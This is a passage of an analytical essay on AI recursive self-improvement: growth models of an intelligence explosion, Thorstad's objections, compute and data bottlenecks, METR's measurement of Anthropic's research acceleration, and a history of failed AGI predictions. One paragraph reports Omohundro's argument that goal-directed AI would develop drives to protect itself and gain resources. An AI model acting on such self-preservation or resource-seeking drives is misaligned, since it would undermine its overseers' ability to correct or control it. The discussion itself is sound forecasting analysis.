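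Even the fastest of these rates would only let a small team catch up with where the large labs used to be. If a team with $1 million and a lab with $100 million use the same public methods, the lab can do 100 times as much, however cheap a given model becomes. To match the lab, the team would need a secret method 100 times as efficient as everyone else's, and a breakout would require an even more efficient one. The whole field would take more than four years to make a 100-fold gain at threefold a year, or about 20 months at 16-fold. Byrnes's simple core of intelligence would be such a method if it exists, but none of the small teams described here has shown a private advantage close to that size.

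### Projects that nobody announces

All of these teams were looking for investors, customers, prizes or credit from other researchers, and a project that wanted none of these would not appear in the record. The lack of reports is better evidence against expensive secret projects than against cheap ones. Recursive had not officially launched when the *Financial Times* reported on its funding, four months after it was founded. Raising half a billion dollars involves too many people to stay quiet, and a secret project on that scale would probably leak too. But someone doing the $7,000 training run that Byrnes imagines would need no investors and could rent the chips with a credit card.

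## How far AI speeds up AI research in the leading labs

A large laboratory could also pull far ahead of its rivals by having its models do the research for their successors. It already has the chips, the staff and the strongest models, so it would not need to suddenly discover a new design. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, a tiny example of such a loop. In November 2026, outside investigators reported a far larger effect at Anthropic.

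### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

Suppose AI does all of a lab's research and the lab never buys another chip. Software quality here means how much useful work the same chips can do, so doubling it lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

To double quality once, the lab must multiply its total effort by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the lab now has twice as many AI researchers, so the time needed changes by a factor of:

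2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the lab gets six doublings in three years and ten more in the following five months. The total time never exceeds 41 months, however many doublings there are. No real process can double infinitely often, so the result means that progress keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

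At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. The first five take almost ten years, and progress keeps slowing even though the work needs no people. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. Good's intelligence explosion therefore happens only if *r* is above 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that also works when people still do part of the research. It multiplies *r* by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress speeds up without more staff or chips. In the simple model, the two added quantities cancel out, which leaves only *r*.

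### Estimates of *r*

Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1. They took an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and noted that the leading labs' staff and the world's stock of AI chips had also been growing about threefold a year. Efficiency therefore doubled about once for each doubling of research effort.

Other estimates of efficiency would change the answer. The table uses several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Every row is based on the assumption that research effort tripled each year.

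| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 3.3 times |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.00 | The same |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 0.92 times |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 0.70 times |

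Published figures are therefore consistent with both a runaway and a slowdown. Even with a value above 1, takeoff could be slow. If the value were 1.14 and the first doubling took 12 months, the runaway would take about 12 years.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI coding already contributes much to research, effort has grown more than threefold and *r* is lower than in the table. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, according to the economics blog Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

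Today's measurements may not hold, either. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that it's good at and is then held back by the rest. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach human level, but denies that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A claim that large needs very strong evidence, and he finds the published arguments weak.

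Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately more intelligent design. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of a field, when easy discoveries remained. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. This requires each gain to get easier as the AI improves. Bostrom inferred that from the steady doubling of computing power under roughly constant effort, but the effort was far from constant. Thorstad compares the model to a 1960 population model in which the number of people reached infinity in 2026.

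His other objections concern what would slow the growth down.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

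The chip example is weaker evidence against a runaway than it seems. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while yearly research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. If total effort grew at the same rate as yearly effort, *r* for chips was around 5, well above the threshold, even though each doubling took more work than the last. Harder ideas slow a runaway only if their difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers. Drug research is a precedent less favorable to a runaway, and nobody knows whether AI will resemble chips or drugs over many rounds of improvement.

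**The slowest part of a process limits how much AI can speed up the whole.** If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leaves the last tenth alone, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), human review of code has become Anthropic's new bottleneck. Such bottlenecks are a strong argument against endless growth, but a lab that worked ten times as fast as its rivals could still pull far ahead of them.

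**Resources and physics set limits.** Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. A loop that improves software can run for a while on chips a lab already owns, though software must have limits too.

**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Computer chips hold over 30 million times as many transistors as in 1972, but nobody would call computers 30 million times as intelligent. Thorstad reports that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

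This last point depends on the scale. Elo ratings, which measure strength in chess and Go, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. The simple model also doesn't require AI researchers to become more intelligent, only more numerous or faster. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by asking how much extra research each gain in capability produces.

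Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that takes AI many orders of magnitude beyond human ability, but a breakout by one lab would need much less growth. If a lab's software quality doubled three times in a spurt and then stopped improving, the lab would still have eight times the software quality of its rivals, provided they could not copy its gains.

### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

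AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of its models. If better software let a lab run a hundred times as many AI researchers on the same chips, each would have a hundredth as much computing for experiments. If good ideas have to be tested, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computing time.

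Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. When a training run takes half the computation, the lab can do twice as many on the same hardware. They argue that progress could therefore keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, and they give the same answer to the objection that training runs take too long.

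Their answer works if a useful experiment stays the same size. If researchers can trust only tests on models nearly as large as the newest ones, every generation needs bigger tests and the savings disappear. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing by examining changes in the relative prices of the two. They later joined Cunningham's group, which calls their findings inconclusive. A decisive test would randomly vary how much labour and computing research teams receive, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

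Gundlach and colleagues found that many better algorithms help mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, an improved algorithm is useless without a larger training run, so a lab with a fixed number of chips would stop making progress. But perhaps researchers found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that would work at large scale. If so, a lab that ran short of chips could look for methods that work at small scale, which are also the methods a small team would need.

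Data could be scarce too. An AI can write a million mathematics problems and keep those whose answers check out. This already works for mathematics and code, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), but it's much harder where a machine can't check the answer. Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, thinks that AI can learn to solve problems in general only through slow and expensive work in the real world, so an automated lab could not produce a general superintelligence from inside a data centre. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence and a long supply of easy discoveries took AI from failing at sums to doing research in a few years. The comparison leaves out that checking a proof takes far fewer resources than checking a new way of training a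 large model.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that gets better at improving its own algorithms from AI that gets better at everything. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the first kind. That loop could accelerate for some time, bringing rapid gains in software and mathematics but having little effect on most of the economy.

### What the labs have measured

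Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, nearly all of them its own. Its R&D Automation Index classifies research work on a scale designed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes the scale, which starts at AL0, where people work without AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it does everything from noticing a problem to putting the solution into use, with nobody involved.

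By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, but none was fully autonomous, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic drew these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating.

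The share of research work that AI leads doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If the 26 per cent that Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be higher, because AI also helps with the rest of the work, or lower, because people have to supervise and correct AI.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. This was the company's own assessment. It also reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

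Well-defined tasks leave out much of what researchers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the published results in one benchmark to nearly all of them within fifteen months. But in Kirgis and colleagues' study of two unpublished papers, described earlier, agents did all the engineering and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, but this is one of the few tests in which outsiders judged open-ended work.

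The best measurement of actual speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed Anthropic employees to find out how fast the company's models were improving on benchmarks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

They found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes this as Anthropic making about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

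As recently as September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace. Its later estimate, published with the model Haiku 5.5, was a speedup of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

The gain for the whole company is much smaller than its employees' estimates of their own gains.

| What increased | By how much | Who supplied the figure |
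|---|---|---|
| Work per researcher with Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 4 times | Anthropic's staff |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day (2024 to mid-2026) | About 8 times | Anthropic |
| Work per employee with the best internal model (October 2026) | About 12 times | Anthropic's staff |
| Speed at which the models improve (since October 2025) | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

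METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence because it came from employees' quick answers to informal polls. Even if the answers were right, an engineer who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait for chips, for an experiment to finish or for a colleague to approve the change.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

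Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the report on trust. Some researchers at rival companies complained of a lack of rigour, according to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) in Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee's newsletter. Others objected that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training computation answers part of this objection, but a lab also uses chips for experiments and for running its AI researchers.

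### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on research productivity was still below the threshold they had calculated, a 15 per cent gain for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's researchers had reported a fourfold gain over 16 points of progress since early 2025, or about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, but added that the gain per point had been increasing and might cross the threshold soon.

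METR's later report doesn't contradict this. Nine per cent is about 0.6 of the 15 per cent required. Suppose for simplicity that the loop has a strength of 0.5, so that every gain eventually leads to half as much again. That half leads to a quarter, and so on:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Progress would double in speed and stay at that speed, as long as staff and chips kept growing at their old rates. A lab can therefore double its pace with a loop that is much too weak to run away. But each equal increase in the loop's strength speeds up progress more than the last. At a strength of 0.75, progress becomes four times as fast, and at 1 the sum has no limit. A loop that was still getting stronger could go from a useful aid to a runaway without any single dramatic discovery.

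Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, considered the loop much weaker in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimated that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. That is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used above, which would speed up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. He argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, that diminishing returns would make each further gain require more chips and money, and that AI progress had not yet shown signs of accelerating. METR's report has since weakened the last argument, at least for one company, but the other two still stand. Naam also said that he might be wrong and that better data were needed.

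Anthropic seems to expect more. A few days before METR's report, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed that threshold, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

### Is one lab pulling away?

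No lab has pulled away from the others in public rankings so far. On Epoch AI's index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some of this turnover reflects release timing, since a company often leads only because its model is the newest.

The gap between the leading labs was also small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports ratings from a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek, 79 points behind Anthropic, would still win about 39 per cent of comparisons with it.

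These figures are older than METR's evidence, and a small lead could grow quickly if only one company accelerated. A lab that makes two years of progress each year while its rivals make one gains a year on them annually. If they all double their pace, the gap stays the same in years of progress but takes half as long to close. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in AI coding suggests that it, like Anthropic, uses its models this way, but METR examined only Anthropic, so outsiders can't compare how much the two companies have accelerated.

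The rankings also cover only publicly available models. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. When METR published, Model 2 had existed for at least three months, about twice as long as the typical public lead. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when these models are included. With the released models alone, someone could argue that one unusually good model had interrupted an otherwise steady trend.

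A company could be well ahead of its public rank, and its best unreleased model could be speeding up its research for months before rivals knew the model existed. But those rivals have unreleased models too, which may be just as good.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Hanson had expected leads to stay small because rivals see and copy each other's work. If McCandlish is right that the details are worth copying, keeping them secret slows that copying and prevents outsiders from telling how large Anthropic's lead has become.

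## Researchers' predictions of general AI since the 1950s

When a lab keeps its evidence private, outsiders have little to go on except its staff's predictions of when general AI will arrive. Researchers have made such predictions since the 1950s. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and most of the predictions failed, though secondhand accounts have made some of them sound sillier than they were.

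### What the first researchers wrote

The 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College gave AI its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1955) and his co-authors, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, asked for ten people for two months. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. This was a more modest goal than building a thinking machine in one summer, which people often say was the plan. Fifty years later McCarthy said the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than they had thought.

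Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made bolder predictions in a 1957 speech. They said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future", in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They gave no date for this, but they predicted that within ten years critics would admire music written by a computer and a computer would be world chess champion. University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science* places the chess prediction on page 7 of the printed version. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than they had predicted.

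*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) checks many such quotations against the originals. Simon's most famous claim is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser found it in a 1960 text. In that text, Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. He was describing what machines could technically do, and he still expected people to have jobs. Even so, no machine came close to that level of ability by 1980 or 1985.

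In 1959, I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 for the start of the intelligence explosion and put the cost at roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. This central date was sixteen years later than the one he had chosen in 1962.

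Minsky, who died in 2016, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Both quotations are genuine, but the most extreme one attributed to him probably isn't. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher, Bert Raphael, said that Darrach had invented quotations and described demonstrations that never happened. In the same article, Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon for months.

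Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate that general AI would take four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that estimate before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he had been.

Some of their contemporaries were cautious. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to think together for a period before computers could think on their own, and said this period might last 10 years or 500.

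### The later dates

By the mid-1970s most researchers had learned to avoid such promises. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser studied has only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three are estimates of when computers would match the brain's computing power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn one another against promising too much.

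Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) estimated that the brain performs ten trillion operations a second. He expected that much computing power to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. The hardware came early. A games console that sold for $500 in 2020 has about that much computing power, but it is not as intelligent as a person.

Vernor Vinge is best known for predicting in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. In *Technological Singularity*, he mentions a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and responds with specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same window. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that superhuman AI would arrive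 in the first third of this century, or by 2033.

The Singularity Institute made the prediction closest to the story of the three researchers. Yudkowsky and a few others founded it in 2000 to build a seed AI. On its early website, the institute guessed that its program would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It never built such a program and turned to studying the risks instead. Hugo de Garis's billion-neuron brain, due in 2001, was another small project of those years that missed its date. In 2006 Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI with a small company, gave a talk promising a positive Singularity in ten years "if we really, really try". The prediction is difficult to score because it depends on how hard people tried.

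Two well-known predictions are for years still to come. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long said that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | A significant advance on at least one of several basic problems | Summer 1956 | Disappointing, by McCarthy's account |
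| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late |
| Simon, 1960 (often dated 1965) | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | An intelligence explosion | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Mid-1990s | Missed |
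| Minsky in *Life*, 1970 (denied) | A machine as intelligent as an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, if he said it |
| Moravec, 1988 | The brain's computing power for $10 million | 2010 | Met, without general AI |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, from 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open; depends on the rules |
| Singularity Institute, about 2001 | Its own program passes human level | 2008 to 2010, at latest 2020 | Missed |
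| Goertzel, 2006 | A positive Singularity, given enough effort | 2016 | Missed; condition disputed |
| Legg, 2011 | Even odds of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |

### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

Famous predictions alone can't show what researchers usually expected. The Singularity Institute, which had already made a failed prediction of its own, commissioned a wider search that found 257 predictions about AI. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

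Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He used the midpoint if a predictor gave a range, the named year if a predictor gave it even odds, and the median for a group of experts. When someone predicted partial AI or superintelligence instead, he used the date without adjusting it. Some statements required judgement, since "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

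Experts often disagreed by fifty years, and seven predictions fell after 2100. Dates 16 to 25 years ahead were the most common, making up 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert and 13 of the other 33. Such a date is soon enough to interest people, but the predictor may have retired by the time the prediction fails.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between predictors' ages and how long they expected AI to take.

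The finding that attracted the most attention, that experts and laypeople gave the same kinds of answer, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained that the public spreadsheet's "expert authority" column recorded how a person had reached the prediction, and that no column recorded whether the person was an expert. Experts who gave an unexplained opinion got a tick in the "expert authority" column, as did laypeople who relied on experts, but experts who used a model or an argument did not.

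The column has 62 ticks, the same as the number of experts in the paper. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and two others appear on both sides because they gave reasons on one occasion but not on another. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, has a tick. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by occupation. The table also includes the median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

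| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups' predictions differ by decades. The samples are tiny, with only six futurists and six people in the last group since 2000, but the pattern makes sense. People who try to build general AI may know something that others don't, or may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* judges that this selection effect alone could shift their dates by decades. A small team that sets out to evolve general AI will consist almost entirely of such people, which is a reason to discount its own forecast.

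After the correction, the predictions still differ widely and the cluster remains, though among AI researchers who weren't working on general AI it shrinks to about a quarter of the predictions.

### Do old failures resemble new predictions?

Another of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments has not held up. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their time spans were about the same as those of the whole set. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults.

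AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found a selection effect in this reasoning. Suppose three people in 1990 predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and three people in 2000 do the same. By 2012, three of the six predictions have failed: the two shorter ones from 1990 and the shortest from 2000. The failed predictions average 13 years, against 20 for all six, because shorter predictions fail sooner, even though people chose the same distances in both years. If the failed predictions in the real data resembled the whole set, the later predictors must have chosen different distances from the earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

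AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions, and found that those made before and after 2000 placed general AI about equally far in the future. If the earlier forecasters had a bad method, this similarity counts somewhat against the later ones. The exceptions were the six predictions from before 1980, which all gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years. This would happen by chance only once in 64 times.

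### Five famous predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh read a few predictions closely and asked what a sensible person should have made of them at the time. The paper repeats the faulty comparison of experts and laypeople, but its five case studies don't depend on that comparison.

The Dartmouth proposal came from researchers who were as well qualified as anyone alive. Between them, they had built computers and founded information theory, and they broke the problem into sensible parts. Armstrong and colleagues think the researchers went wrong by assuming that a concept people grasp easily, such as the meaning of a sentence, would be easy to program. A standard computer of the time had about nine kilobytes of memory. Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions very wrong. That seems harsh, because the proposal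 promised only an advance on one or more problems.

In a 1965 report, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He said that early successes would lead to grand claims and then to disappointment, and that the programs of the day could not cope with ambiguity or context. He was right, and for the right reasons, and Muehlhauser, who had expected the report to be poor, came to the same view after reading it. But Dreyfus also suggested that digital computers were near their limit.

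**John Searle's Chinese room.** In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Searle meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding, and he set no limit on what a program could do. Armstrong and colleagues still draw a testable prediction from his reasoning, that programs that shuffle symbols with labels such as "red" and "block" would not lead to general AI. Researchers did largely abandon that approach.

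In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers later judged 172 separate statements from them, allowing two extra years for each to come true. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. That is respectable for specific claims made a decade ahead. But Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 in his own reviews, so he doesn't seem to have learned much from his misses.

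Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any AI with a goal would develop "drives" to protect itself and gain resources, because both would help it achieve the goal. He gave no date for this prediction. Armstrong and colleagues accept that an AI could develop such drives, but find less support for the claim that it very probably would.

In 1965, anyone judging by credentials would have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth group's predictions over Dreyfus's. Armstrong and colleagues recommend trusting explicit models more than personal judgement. Their best example is Kurzweil, whose extrapolation of computing trends was more accurate than his assessment of his own record.

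### Why the record is hard to read

People who expect AI soon have more reason to say so publicly. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier. Most early AI papers gave no date, and those papers are rarely quoted. Histories of AI also seldom quote John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, although he was a better forecaster than McCarthy and Minsky at a panel in 1961. When they tried to persuade him that computers would soon do much more, he asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

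Most of the surviving forecasts also come from a few sources. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 in the cleaned collection came from the first AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for the forecasts worked for an institute that belonged to the futurist group. Searchers with other contacts might have found quite different predictions.

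Definitions of general AI have shifted too. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that within about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of such conversations, so Turing's date was about 25 years too early. Yet few people concluded that general AI had arrived, because a machine that chats well may still be unable to run a project. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 may already have come true under Turing's rules, but he has a bet on a version with much longer interviews.

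These failed predictions are easy to over-interpret. Until general AI exists, every predicted date that has passed will have been wrong, whether general AI is two years away or two hundred. In 1902, every past date predicted for powered flight had also been wrong, and the Wright brothers flew the next year. It can also be reasonable to keep predicting that general AI is the same number of years away. If a forecaster gives it a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any year, there is an even chance that it arrives within twenty years. If it has not arrived ten years later and she has learned nothing new, she should still say twenty years.

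The failed predictions show that researchers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Good gave a range of 1972 to 1989 to allow for error, but it was still too narrow. This is a reason to widen ranges in both directions, rather than to favour late dates over early ones.

### Sceptics who were wrong

Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of 1965, and two years later a later program, Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack, beat him. He was right that strong chess programs were a long way off, but digital computers did eventually play chess well.

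After Deep Blue's victory, sceptics turned to Go, which has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's style of search. Johnson (1997), in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Specialists came closer but also overestimated the time needed. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, reluctantly guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, nineteen years after Hut's prediction.

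Predictions about what language models could not do have failed faster. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could say that the object would move. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get top marks on five of six of his exams before 2029, and GPT-4 got its first A that March. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews writes that he knew several people who staked their careers on AI, including one who later co-founded Anthropic, and admits that he thought it was a bad bet.

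Sceptics were too confident that machines could not do particular tasks, but success at those tasks has often meant less than either they or the optimists expected. Many researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a program that mastered chess would have reached the core of human thought, but Deep Blue mastered chess and could do nothing else.

### What the heads of the laboratories said

Heads of AI labs see unreleased models, so they should have an advantage in short-term predictions. They also have a motive to impress investors. Several of the dates they predicted fell in 2025 and 2026.

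Elon Musk made two predictions, in interviews in July 2020 and April 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made predictions about code at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made predictions in two blog posts, *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*, and in an announcement of the company's research goals.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome |
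|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person, probably next year, within two years | End of 2025 to April 2026 | Missed |
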